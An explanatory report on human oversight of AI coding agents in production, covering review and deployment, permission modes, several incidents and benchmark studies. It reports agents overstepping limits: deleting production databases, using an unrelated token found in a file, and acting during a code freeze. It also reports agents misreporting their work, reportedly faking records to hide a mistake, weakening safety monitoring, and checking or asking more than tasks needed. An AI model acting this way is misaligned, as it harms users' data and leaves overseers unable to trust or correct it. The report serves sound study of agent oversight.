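# Human oversight of AI coding agents that change software in production

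## How a software change reaches production and where people can check it

Coding agents are AI systems that plan a software task and carry it out by editing files, running commands and calling other tools. Two well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Developers use them on software that people already depend on, such as online shops, payroll systems and booking sites. Engineers call the running version of such software, with its real data, *production*, to distinguish it from the copies they use for testing. Human oversight covers what people do to direct a coding agent, limit what it can do, check its work and repair its mistakes.

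JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% of professional developers used a coding agent at work at least weekly in May–July 2026, based on a survey of more than 15,000 of them. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, counted every kind of use, so the figure includes developers whose agents never work on production software.

### From an edit to a running system

Suppose the order page of an online shop has a typo, "free delivrey". A developer, or an agent working for one, finds the file that contains the text and corrects the word. So far, the correction exists only in one working copy. The team's shared code is in a repository, which also keeps the history of every earlier change. Version-control software compares the working copy with the repository and produces a *diff*, which lists the lines that the change adds, removes or alters. Here, the diff shows the misspelled line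 removed and the corrected line added.

Automated tests run next. These small programs call the shop's code and compare the result with the expected one. For example, a test might order two items and check the total. Probably no test checks the word "delivery", so the tests pass both before and after the correction.

The next step is code review, in which someone examines the diff. On many platforms, the author requests a review by opening a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the shared code. Google has published a detailed account of its review procedure, which it applies to almost every change. The author uploads a snapshot of the change, can have automated tools comment on it, and sends it to a reviewer. The reviewer comments on the diff and the author revises it until the reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". Google requires three approvals, though one reviewer may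 give all three. An engineer other than the author must confirm that the code is comprehensible and does what the author claims. An owner of that part of the codebase must agree that the change belongs there and that the team can maintain it. Someone trained in the programming language must check the style. Authors with the right standing can give the ownership and style approvals for their own changes.

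Outside Google, that last rule is called "segregation of duties". DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, guidance from a research programme on software delivery, describes it as a common regulatory requirement that someone other than the author approve a change, so that no individual controls the process from end to end. The rule is harder to apply when an agent writes the change. A team can treat the developer who asked for the change as the author and find a second person to review it, or treat that developer as the reviewer, in which case only one person looks at the change.

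After approval, someone merges the change, which adds it to the shared code. The customer still sees "delivrey" until a separate step, deployment, puts the new version on the machines that serve the shop. In a chapter on release engineering published by O'Reilly, Google engineers write that some teams build a new version every hour and choose which one to deploy. Other teams deploy every build that passes all its tests, which they call "Push on Green". On those teams, a reviewer who approves a merge has in effect approved the release too, because nobody makes a further decision. Google engineers writing for USENIX (2014), an association of computer systems specialists, say a production update takes dozens of steps and sometimes hundreds, including changes to the structure of databases.

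Once the new version is live, monitoring software tracks measures such as error rates and orders per minute, and alerts an engineer when they look wrong. The engineer can then order a rollback, which restores the previous version. Many teams also release the new version to a small share of users first, which is called a canary release.

### The loop in which an agent works

An agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program, often called a harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's harness works. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, a description of the working environment and a list of available tools. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output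 to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user without requesting another tool call. A single user request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

Fixing the misspelling might take four or five passes through the loop. The model requests a search for "delivrey", then the contents of the file where it was found, then an edit, then a test run, and finally reports that it has fixed the word.

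The model only emits text, and the harness carries out the actions, so a person or a program can refuse each request before it is executed. As Bolin points out, an agent's output also includes the changes its tool calls have made along the way, not just its closing message. Someone who reads only "I fixed the typo" has not checked those changes.

Whether a person gets the chance to refuse an action depends on a setting. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the Claude Code documentation, describes a typical range. In Manual mode the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. A looser mode lets it edit files in its working folder without asking, but it still asks before running most other commands. In Plan mode the agent investigates and writes a proposal, and it normally cannot edit the code until the user accepts the proposal. In auto mode a second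 model, a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. A bypass mode removes nearly every request for approval.

Anthropic has made auto mode the default for interactive sessions in recent versions, so unless users change the setting, a model now gives most of the approvals that a person used to give. Cursor's *Auto-review* describes a similar classifier that blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and only about 7% of conversations in that mode interrupt the user. Such a system is meant to interrupt users rarely, and these figures don't show whether the other 96% of actions should have run. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review on sensitive operations.

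### Two routes to production

The corrected spelling reached customers through a diff that someone could read, test, approve and reverse. An agent can also change production directly. It can run a command that deletes records from the live database, or shut down a server through a cloud provider's API (the interface through which programs give one another instructions). These actions do not change the code in the repository, so there is no diff to review, and returning to an earlier version of the code does not restore the records or the server.

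People made changes directly in production long before agents did. In *Zero Touch Prod*, a talk about Google's systems, Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) attributed many outages to mistakes people made this way, including typing errors and tests run against the wrong system. In one scenario from their slides (USENIX, 2019), an engineer who wants to "just" reboot some servers and delete old data writes a quick script that nobody reviews. A mistake in a wildcard, a symbol that stands for any matching text, extends the script to every machine and to other data stores. The script takes effect immediately and leaves "no traceability". Google responded by requiring every change to production to come from automation, pass a software check beforehand, or go through an emergency procedure that records its use.

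An agent can write and run such a script in seconds. Anthropic describes an example, adapted from its internal incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel lines of work within a repository). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete command, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The damage was to a repository rather than a running service, but the incident resembles the direct route because a vague request led to one irreversible command with no diff.

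Teams can move some direct actions onto the reviewable route. With "infrastructure as code", engineers describe their servers and networks in files, and software adjusts the real ones to match. Google Cloud's *Automate and manage change* recommends keeping those files under version control, which shows who changed what and when, and makes changes easier to undo. This helps only if the agent has no other way to reach the same systems. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which limits what the agent's commands can reach, covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself provides. Add-on tools that connect the agent to outside services must enforce their own limits. An agent whose commands cannot reach the customer database might therefore still reach it through an add-on tool.

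*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study, found that only 20% of the developers it studied logged or audited what their agents did. For the rest, the only record of a direct action may be whatever the database or cloud service keeps. The study recommends treating code review and the approval of agents' actions as separate checks.

### What makes a change consequential

A *consequential change* is a change to production that could harm users, data or other systems, or that is hard to undo. To help identify one, people can ask whom the change affects, how far the damage can spread (what engineers call its *blast radius*), and whether anyone can undo it.

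Every visitor to the shop sees the corrected spelling, but the worst likely outcome is another misspelling, which another quick deployment can fix. This assumes the word is only there for people to read. If it were a status label that the warehouse's software looks for, correcting it could stop parcels from leaving. At the other extreme, deleting the shop's customer table affects all customers and every program that reads their records. Recovery depends on a backup, which will lack any changes made since it was created.

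Problems with a change to a billing rule are less obvious. Say the shop charges business customers a late fee after thirty days, and a developer asks an agent to make it fourteen. The diff may alter a single number. An old test that expects thirty will fail, but an agent following the request will update it too, and then all the tests pass. The tests don't check whether some customers have contracts that promise thirty days. Once the change is live, customers who pay in their third or fourth week owe a fee they did not owe before. Rolling back the code might take minutes, but by then the shop has sent invoices, collected money and passed the charges to its accounting system. Someone has to find the customers, refund them and correct the books, which takes longer.

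The size of a diff is therefore a poor guide to its importance, and the two dangerous changes need different checks. Anthropic lists the actions that auto mode blocks by default, including production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage, migrations that change the structure or contents of production databases, and switching features on or off for live users. A deletion can be recognised from its command, but when the agent makes the billing change, it is editing an ordinary file in the working folder, and auto mode normally allows such edits without consulting the classifier. The default rules block the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, but they let it push directly to the repository's main branch unless the repository has its own protections. If a team deploys every passing build from an unprotected main branch, the new late fee could reach customers before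 anyone has read the diff.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its agents and models, and according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, only a tiny fraction of actions had irreversible consequences. A person asked to approve every action would therefore see a dangerous request only after a very long run of harmless ones.

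### Where a person can act

People can intervene before the agent starts, while it works, at review, at release and after the change is live. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about what they do. Before the work, developers wrote instruction files, listed things the agent must never delete, and drafted plans with the agent, often splitting a task into pieces small enough to test separately. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. They talked most about reviewing the result. One developer read and approved every line in work that belonged to a larger system, while another was content to let the agent "run wild" on a demonstration. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and the interviews date from mid-2025,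 so the proportions may differ at other firms or with agents that now run for much longer.

Experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), a study of how much freedom to give coding agents, also tended to prefer a few well-placed checks. Of the 21 users, 11 wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected occurred. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that the developers it studied delegated review to agents more than any other supervisory task, while some saved human review for the end, after several rounds of review by agents.

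Releasing a change and dealing with its effects require different knowledge from the earlier steps. The person who decides when the new late fee goes live may know that the accounts department closes its books tomorrow, or that a large customer is about to renew. After the release, a person can read complaints about problems that monitoring doesn't record as errors, order a rollback and organise the refunds.

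### Approving and watching

At any of these points, a person may either have to approve an action before it starts or watch it and be able to interrupt it. If the person doesn't respond, an action that needs approval stays on hold, while one that is already running finishes.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels of agent autonomy. At the top two, the human is an "approver" or an "observer". An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants consent for a consequential action. An observer can read the logs and can intervene only with an emergency off-switch. Much everyday work with coding agents falls between these two roles. Osmani writes in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* that software engineers usually give the agent a bounded task and stay nearby, able to interrupt but mostly uninvolved.

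As users gain experience, they shift from approving an agent's actions to watching it work. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, citing Anthropic's study, reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, and that by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Digital Watch notes that the experienced users also interrupted more often, so they were still paying attention. Full autonomy was still a minority practice in the spring of 2026. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making unapproved changes to systems.

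When approval requests are frequent and dull, people start approving them without checking. Feng and colleagues leave this problem open, along with how an agent could reliably know which actions are consequential enough to ask about. Someone watching the agent can't stop an action that finishes before they notice it. A person who glances at the screen every few minutes has time to stop a billing change that must still pass through review, but not a command that empties a table in under a second.

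## What agents missed in reported production incidents

In four incidents between July 2025 and July 2026, a coding agent directly deleted or replaced part of a live system. In a fifth case, at Amazon's online shop, an engineer followed bad advice from an AI tool. Much of the evidence comes from parties with an interest in who is blamed, such as a customer who lost data or a company that sells the tool.

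### PocketOS: a staging task that reached production

PocketOS, which sells software that car rental firms use to run their bookings, payments and fleets, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab responded for Railway, the company that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both accounts include the same command, so they agree on what the agent did.

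The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system where the team tests changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway's servers. The deletion required a token, a string of characters that shows a program has permission, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing the web addresses of PocketOS's services, but Railway's API also accepted it for deleting the volume. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the production data, along with the backups that Crane could see.

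Crane then asked the agent for an explanation. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model composes such a reply afterward from the conversation so far, and it may not match whatever produced the command. The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, which did not show that live customers depended on it.

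The reply also quoted one of the agent's standing rules, which forbade destructive commands in git, a version-control program, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, the rule does not cover databases. Crane concludes that written rules are only advisory for a model, and that the services an agent calls have to enforce limits.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway offers no way to restrict a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including one limited to a single project and environment, but concedes that the token creation steps did not make this choice obvious. Both may be partly right. A token limited to staging should not have been able to delete production data. But Crane needed a token to manage web addresses, presumably those of the live service, and Abdelwahab lists no token limited to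 that task. On this description, a token limited to production could still have deleted the volume.

A delay would have been a more reliable protection. Railway's dashboard, the web page where people manage their systems, already held deletions for 48 hours so users could undo them, but the API deleted immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

Crane first restored a backup that was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but Stripe, the payment processor, was still billing them. Railway, which keeps its own off-site backups, later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look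 unavailable in the dashboard. Crane also says the data is back, Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

### Claude Opus 5: a live database in place of a disposable one

The developer in the July 2026 case had deliberately given the agent access to production. The most detailed account is Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, a Russian news report whose title quotes the agent's admission of fault. The developer was reworking the comparison pages of a personal website and connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's Supabase-hosted database. The agent could explore the code, run commands, and fix problems in the database's structure and contents without asking.

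In one incident, an agent used Prisma, a program that manages changes to a database's structure. Each change is a file of commands called a migration. To plan a new migration, older versions of Prisma replay the earlier ones in a disposable database called the shadow database. Writing for Prisma's maker, Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that the program empties the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. Hosting companies often don't let Prisma create this database itself, so the user has to supply an address for one, and the agent supplied the address of the production database.

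Prisma emptied the database, as designed, and began to rebuild it from an outdated folder of migrations. The reset affected all 22 tables. The site lost almost 130 entries about tools, along with its users and their reviews. The old migrations did not include the tables for blog posts and access keys, so Prisma did not recreate those two even as empty tables.

The command that deleted the data was `prisma migrate diff`, whose name suggests a harmless comparison. To catch the mistake, a person approving it would have had to read the address after the shadow-database option and recognise it as the live database's. The deletion would have failed if the agent had used a read-only database account, which Antipov reports is the recommended default for agents.

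Madden blames the tools, arguing that makers of database software have for decades left users to avoid the traps themselves, and that agents "just stumble into the pitfalls faster". The article has a commercial purpose, since it promotes a new version of Prisma that has no shadow database. But it describes a danger in the company's own earlier product, and the mechanism matches what Antipov reports. Prisma's documentation did warn users not to give the same address for both databases.

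Within minutes the agent stopped work, wrote that it had to check for damage, and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. Abdelwahab writes that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake and sometimes makes things worse, so this agent responded better than that pattern would predict. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records that the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. These accounts are based on what the developer posted online.

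### Replit: a deletion during a code freeze

*An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that an agent from Replit deleted a live database in July 2025 during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was trying out the agent, which builds applications from plain-language descriptions.

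The Stack attributes the deletion to a command that the agent triggered incorrectly. That leaves open whether the agent targeted the wrong database, misunderstood what the freeze covered, or both. The freeze seems to have been only an instruction, since the agent still had access to delete live data. If someone had revoked that access during the freeze, the same command would have failed.

The Stack also reports that the agent generated fake user records to hide its mistake. The records alone don't show that motive, because an agent that filled an empty table just to get a page working again would leave the same evidence.

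Lemkin restored the data by hand within a couple of hours. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly and called the incident "unacceptable".

### Kiro: an AI failure or a user error

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), allowed the company's own coding agent, Kiro, to make certain changes. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This interrupted Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, for 13 hours. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, identifies the action as a teardown and replacement through CloudFormation, Amazon's system for building servers and other resources from a written description.

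Deleting an environment and rebuilding it from its description is a reasonable repair for an unused test copy, but in production, customers lose the service until the rebuild finishes. It is unclear from the accounts whether Kiro had any sign that customers were using this environment. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times based its original story on four people familiar with the matter. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without human intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

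In a correction published in February 2026, Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program takes on), and said the same could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It described the disruption as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of 39 regions, and said no customer had enquired about it. In remarks quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence". It said Kiro asks for authorisation by default and the employee had "broader permissions than expected".

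Amazon and the newspaper disagree more about what to call the cause than about what happened. A narrower role would have blocked Kiro's attempt to delete the environment, but a more cautious plan would also have prevented the harm, even with the loose role. Amazon is right that an engineer with that role could have deleted the environment by hand, but that doesn't show that an engineer would have chosen to, and the newspaper's sources attribute that choice to the agent. Asking for authorisation by default protects only users who keep the default.

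Amazon's later change to its review rules also suggests that more than one setting was at fault. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the AI tools had an operator's permissions and that AWS did not yet require peer review. Amazon confirms that it has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

Other parts of Amazon's correction are accurate but narrow. Quinn objects that Amazon played down the outage by saying it affected "one of 39 regions", when it took out Cost Explorer for all of AWS's separate mainland China partition. Amazon also called the report of a second AWS incident "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event happened elsewhere within Amazon.

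### Amazon's shop: advice from an outdated wiki

In early March 2026 Amazon's online shop failed several times within a week. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that on 2 March customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. An outage on 5 March reportedly lost it a further 6.3 million orders. The Financial Times describes one outage of nearly six hours, during which customers could not complete purchases or see prices. It says Amazon blamed an erroneous "software code deployment".

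Amazon says that AI tools played a part in only one of these incidents. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Unlike in the other four failures, a person carried out the change with their own access, so limits on what an agent can do would not have prevented it. The engineer could have checked the advice against the running system or asked the team responsible for it. Amazon focuses more on the damage than on the advice, saying that its systems let one user error spread further than it should have. By that reasoning, a slower or more limited release might have contained the damage even if nobody had spotted the bad advice.

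Internal documents that reporters obtained give AI a larger role. The Financial Times quotes a briefing note for a meeting of Amazon's retail engineers, which described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes". The note listed new uses of generative AI, for which Amazon had not yet fully established safeguards, among the contributing factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the reference to AI was removed before the meeting and that the Financial Times saw both versions. A later Fortune article (2026) credits CNBC with reporting the deletion. Business Insider's *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool* cites an internal review that named Q, another of Amazon's AI tools, as a primary contributor to the 2 March incident.

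Amazon replies that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. That statement and the briefing note can both be true, because they cover different periods and kinds of change. The note concerned a pattern that, according to Roytburg, went back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's correction covers a few outages within one week. A change can also be AI-assisted without containing AI-written code, for example when an engineer follows an AI tool's advice but writes the change by hand.

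Amazon's further claim that the cause of the one incident was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept, because by its own description an engineer acted on wrong advice from an AI tool. The review that Business Insider cites may concern the same incident, but Amazon has not given the date of the one it describes. Amazon also denies that it afterwards introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI, while reporters describe extra review for its most critical retail systems.

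### Sorting the causes

**Wrong environment.** The PocketOS agent deleted a production storage volume while working in staging, and Claude Opus 5 gave Prisma the live database where it should have given a disposable one. People make the same mistake. The Google outages that Czapiński and Wolafka describe include some caused by engineers running tests against the wrong system. Madden recalls that older versions of Prisma suggested a complete reset whenever they could not manage a database's state, and that people wiped their databases by following the suggestion. The consequences can differ, however. A person at PocketOS who wanted to delete the volume would probably have used Railway's dashboard and had two days to change their mind. The agent used the API, which had no such delay.

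**Stale information** misled a person in Amazon's case, and outdated migrations made the damage worse in the Claude Opus 5 case. An AI tool may make old information harder to recognise. An engineer who opens a wiki page can often see when it was last edited, and may know that the system has changed since. A tool's answer based on that page may mention neither the date nor the changes.

**Excessive access.** All four agents had enough access to destroy something in production. Excess access does damage only when someone or something makes another mistake. A person with the same permissions could have done as much harm, but few people would search unrelated files for a key to delete storage that nobody had asked them to delete. Abdelwahab similarly argues that a person who types a command knows why they are running it, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift.

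**Some agents misread their instructions.** Replit's agent deleted data during a freeze, and the PocketOS agent treated a routine task as grounds for a deletion. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had read routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. Of the mistakes in this section, this is probably the one an experienced engineer is least likely to make, since they would know without being told that a freeze rules out deleting the database. When people do break a freeze, they usually know they are doing it.

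The clearest example of an unknown dependant is at PocketOS, where the backups depended on the volume they were meant to protect. Railway's documentation stated this, but Crane describes the statement as buried, so a person could easily have missed it too. The restored database also no longer matched Stripe's billing records. Still, in all four agent incidents, the main damage was to what the agent deleted or replaced. None resembles the late-fee change, in which the code works as requested but still harms customers. Such changes may be rare, or they may not make the news.

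### Why these incidents cannot give a failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires a count of failures and a count of the occasions on which an agent could have failed. JetBrains' survey shows that most professional developers use agents every week, but not how often those agents can reach production. The count of failures is incomplete, because an outage goes uncounted if nobody at the company discloses it. Kiro's outage happened in December and became public in February, after people inside Amazon talked to a newspaper.

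The publicity an incident gets doesn't match the damage it did. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within a week. The Claude Opus 5 case concerned a personal website, but it reached the international technology press because the developer posted about it. The developer remarked that older, weaker models had never wiped the database, but one person's experience on one project is weak evidence of which model is safer.

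The cases cannot show whether agents fail more often than people, because mistakes people make without agents attract less attention. Quinn points out that an ordinary AWS outage gets a short entry on a status page and sometimes a summary, while Amazon issued two public corrections within three weeks in response to the two stories about AI. A count of news reports would therefore tend to make agents look worse than engineers. Agent incidents that companies keep quiet would have the opposite effect, and nobody knows how large either effect is.

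There is no agreed count of agent failures even among these five incidents. The Financial Times' sources would include Kiro's outage, but Amazon would exclude it, along with the incident at its shop, where an AI tool gave the advice but no agent acted. Madden, who regards the database deletions as tool failures, would count even fewer.

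## What agents miss in controlled tests and recorded sessions

Unlike news reports, controlled tests include the attempts in which nothing goes wrong. Researchers also decide in advance what the right outcome is, so they can calculate how often agents fail to reach it.

Their studies help to separate two reasons for a mistake. Some information is *discoverable*, meaning that an agent can find it with the access it already has. The PocketOS agent, for example, could have checked whether staging and production shared a volume. Other information is *undiscoverable*, meaning that it isn't recorded anywhere the agent can reach, so the agent has to ask someone. In the late-fee example, an agent can find every line of code that uses the thirty-day limit, but it can't find the contracts that promise thirty days if they are in a sales manager's email. The contracts would be discoverable if the agent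 had access to them.

### Instructions that leave something out

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a request is harmless but incomplete. Each of its 69 operations tasks, such as restarting a service or rolling back a release, is based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. Within a task, the starting environment and the correct action stay the same and only the wording of the request changes. The wording varies in how clearly it states the action (four levels), how precisely it identifies the target (four levels), and whether the action affects a contained development system or a shared or production one (two levels). This gives 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in all.

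One of the tasks is to delete stale branches. Suppose a repository has three branches that look abandoned and the user means only one of them, `alex/login-test` (the names and wording here are invented). The clearest request gives that name. A vague one asks the agent to remove "the old one", which could be any of the three. The agent works in an isolated container with the real version-control program, and nobody approves its commands. When it stops, a script compares the repository with its earlier state:

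- If only `alex/login-test` is gone, the run is a safe success.
- If the agent deleted a colleague's branch, it acted on a wrong target.
- If it ran a command that cleared every old branch, it exceeded the scope, even though the right branch was among them.

The agent can look up each branch's author, last edit and merge status, but not which branch the user means. If it asks, the script that checks its work records only that the task is incomplete. A language model then separates such questions from refusals and from runs that ended with a plan.

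The tests covered three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, in five combinations with the harnesses OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex. Depending on the combination, agents broke at least one limit in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The paper's headline figure, 55.8% to 67.8%, is higher because it excludes runs in which the agent did nothing. Under OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 broke a limit in 46.3% of runs and Haiku in 27.9%, mainly because Haiku acted less often, in about 48% of runs compared with 83% for DeepSeek-v4. When they did act, both broke a limit slightly more than half the time.

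How precisely the request identified the target mattered most. When the request named it exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were safe successes. At the vaguest level, only 8.6% were, yet agents still acted in 36% to 81% of runs, depending on the combination. Agents acted almost as often when there were signs that the action would reach a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when the system was contained (65.5%).

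Ji and colleagues did not test any safeguard, but they varied only the wording, so their results are good evidence that naming the exact target helps. They also recommend a harness with a built-in way to ask the user, but the evidence for that is weaker. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs under its own harness and 10.5% under OpenCode, but broke limits about equally often under both (32.6% and 32.2%) and completed fewer tasks safely under its own. The extra questions seem to have come from runs that would otherwise have ended harmlessly.

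The type of system mattered too. Agents exceeded the scope in 14.4% of runs on tasks such as closing issues, 59.8% on deployment and traffic control, and 77.2% on infrastructure settings. Deleting a branch changes one object, while changing a routing rule can redirect traffic for services not named in the request.

### Missing facts and missing rules

Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, and newer ones are now available. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern on a related set of 128 operations tasks, run on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5, Codex with GPT-5.5, and Qwen Code with Qwen 3.7 Max. When a request named its target, Claude Code and Codex never proposed an action outside the permitted scope, and Qwen Code did so for 3% of requests. When a request gave only a range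 of ticket numbers, the shares rose to 38% for Claude Code, 63% for Codex and 34% for Qwen Code.

The researchers then checked what each agent would have needed to know to stay in scope. Of 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one task, a user asks an agent to delete stale experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but an agent proposed deleting someone else's. The agent could find out who owned each file, but it couldn't tell from that whether the user meant to include other people's files.

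In a further experiment, nine models acted as approvers and judged a fixed set of recorded actions. Given the request and the commands, they approved 58% of the out-of-scope actions. More facts did not help, as they approved 62% when the tools' outputs were added and 59% when the current owner and status of each target were added. Adding one sentence that stated the permitted scope reduced the approval rate to 9%. With the scope stated, the extra facts did help, and the rate fell to 2% with the tools' outputs and 1% with the owner and status as well. Yang and colleagues also had the three agents repeat all 128 tasks with the scope stated, and none of them proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

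This is the clearest evidence that some mistakes call for asking a question and others for looking more closely. But it is limited because the researchers took the scope sentences from the answer key, so each one stated exactly the rule that the task required. A real user would have to think of the rule before knowing that it mattered. Some of these rules are also customary. Many engineers would leave a colleague's files alone without being told, and an agent that did the same by default would need fewer instructions.

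The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar result from a 500-scenario benchmark. Removing the sentence that stated the authorised scope raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. The survey suggests that the agent responds to the presence of such a sentence instead of inferring limits from the task. A simpler possible explanation is that the agent had less information without the sentence.

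Agents also miss problems that they could find with a simple check. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks, agents asked to delete an irrelevant file removed the wrong one without checking which other files imported it. A text search would have found the imports.

Agents can check and ask too often. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) measures unnecessary caution, such as asking the user to reconfirm a decision or testing far beyond the limit the user set. Within Claude Code, the rate of unnecessary caution ranged from 11.2% to 58.7% depending on the model. Models that completed more tasks were not reliably better at judging how much caution a task needed.

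### What developers objected to in real sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions recorded in 1,639 public code repositories from September 2024 to April 2026. They looked for *misalignment*, which they define as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or objects. A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session and extracted possible episodes with supporting quotations. In a second pass, it discarded almost half of them, often because the log did not show what the agent had done. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

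The table lists the seven main kinds. An episode can belong to more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The examples come from the study, and the last column is an interpretation of where the agent could have found what it missed.

| Kind of misalignment | Share of episodes | Example | Where the information was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a stated rule | 38% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration process | In the developer's instructions |
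| Misreading the request | 27% | Built endless scrolling for a developer who seemed to want separate pages | With the developer |
| Misreporting its own work | 23% | Declared a feature complete when a database column was missing | In the running program |
| Writing faulty code | 18% | Wrote a test that expected 1961 from a function that returns 1936 | In the function |
| Misdiagnosing the project | 12% | Blamed stale settings for errors in the code being built | In the build's error messages |
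| Going beyond the request | 10% | Changed a slide's shape when asked why it was landscape | In the wording of the question |
| Running a command wrongly | 3% | Used syntax that the developer's command line did not support | In the working environment |

In most of these examples the agent already had the information or could have got it. The study's analysis of causes supports this. It attributes 36% of episodes to the agent not following a clear instruction, 15% to a vague or incomplete instruction, and 11% to the agent acting before it had gathered enough information about the project. For 27%, there was no clear cause in the log. These labels are approximate, since the model that assigned them agreed with the experts on 72% of a sample.

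The apparent conflict with the finding that 132 of 143 out-of-scope actions broke unstated rules comes largely from how the researchers chose their cases. The operations tasks leave rules out on purpose. Developers complain most readily when an agent breaks a rule they remember giving, and they can't object to a mistake they haven't noticed. If an agent breaks a customer's contract terms and the developer has never read the contract, the session looks like a success.

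The same definition limits what the study can show about who noticed the mistakes. An episode counts only if the developer objected, so mistakes that an agent fixed before anyone complained are mostly missing. Only 9.33% of episodes have a visible resolution. In 91% of those, the agent corrected the problem after the developer objected. In 6% the developer took over, and in 3% the agent corrected itself. These figures show that developers did a lot of correcting, but agents may also have caught many of their own errors that the study didn't count.

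Most episodes did no harm beyond lost time and trust. About 8% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of the 11, a developer wanted to let users log in without passwords. The agent edited the files that describe the service's infrastructure, and the change replaced the store of user accounts, destroying the existing users' data. A later change would have deleted the store again. The tools that apply such changes can list what they will destroy before they act, so the agent could have foreseen the first deletion.

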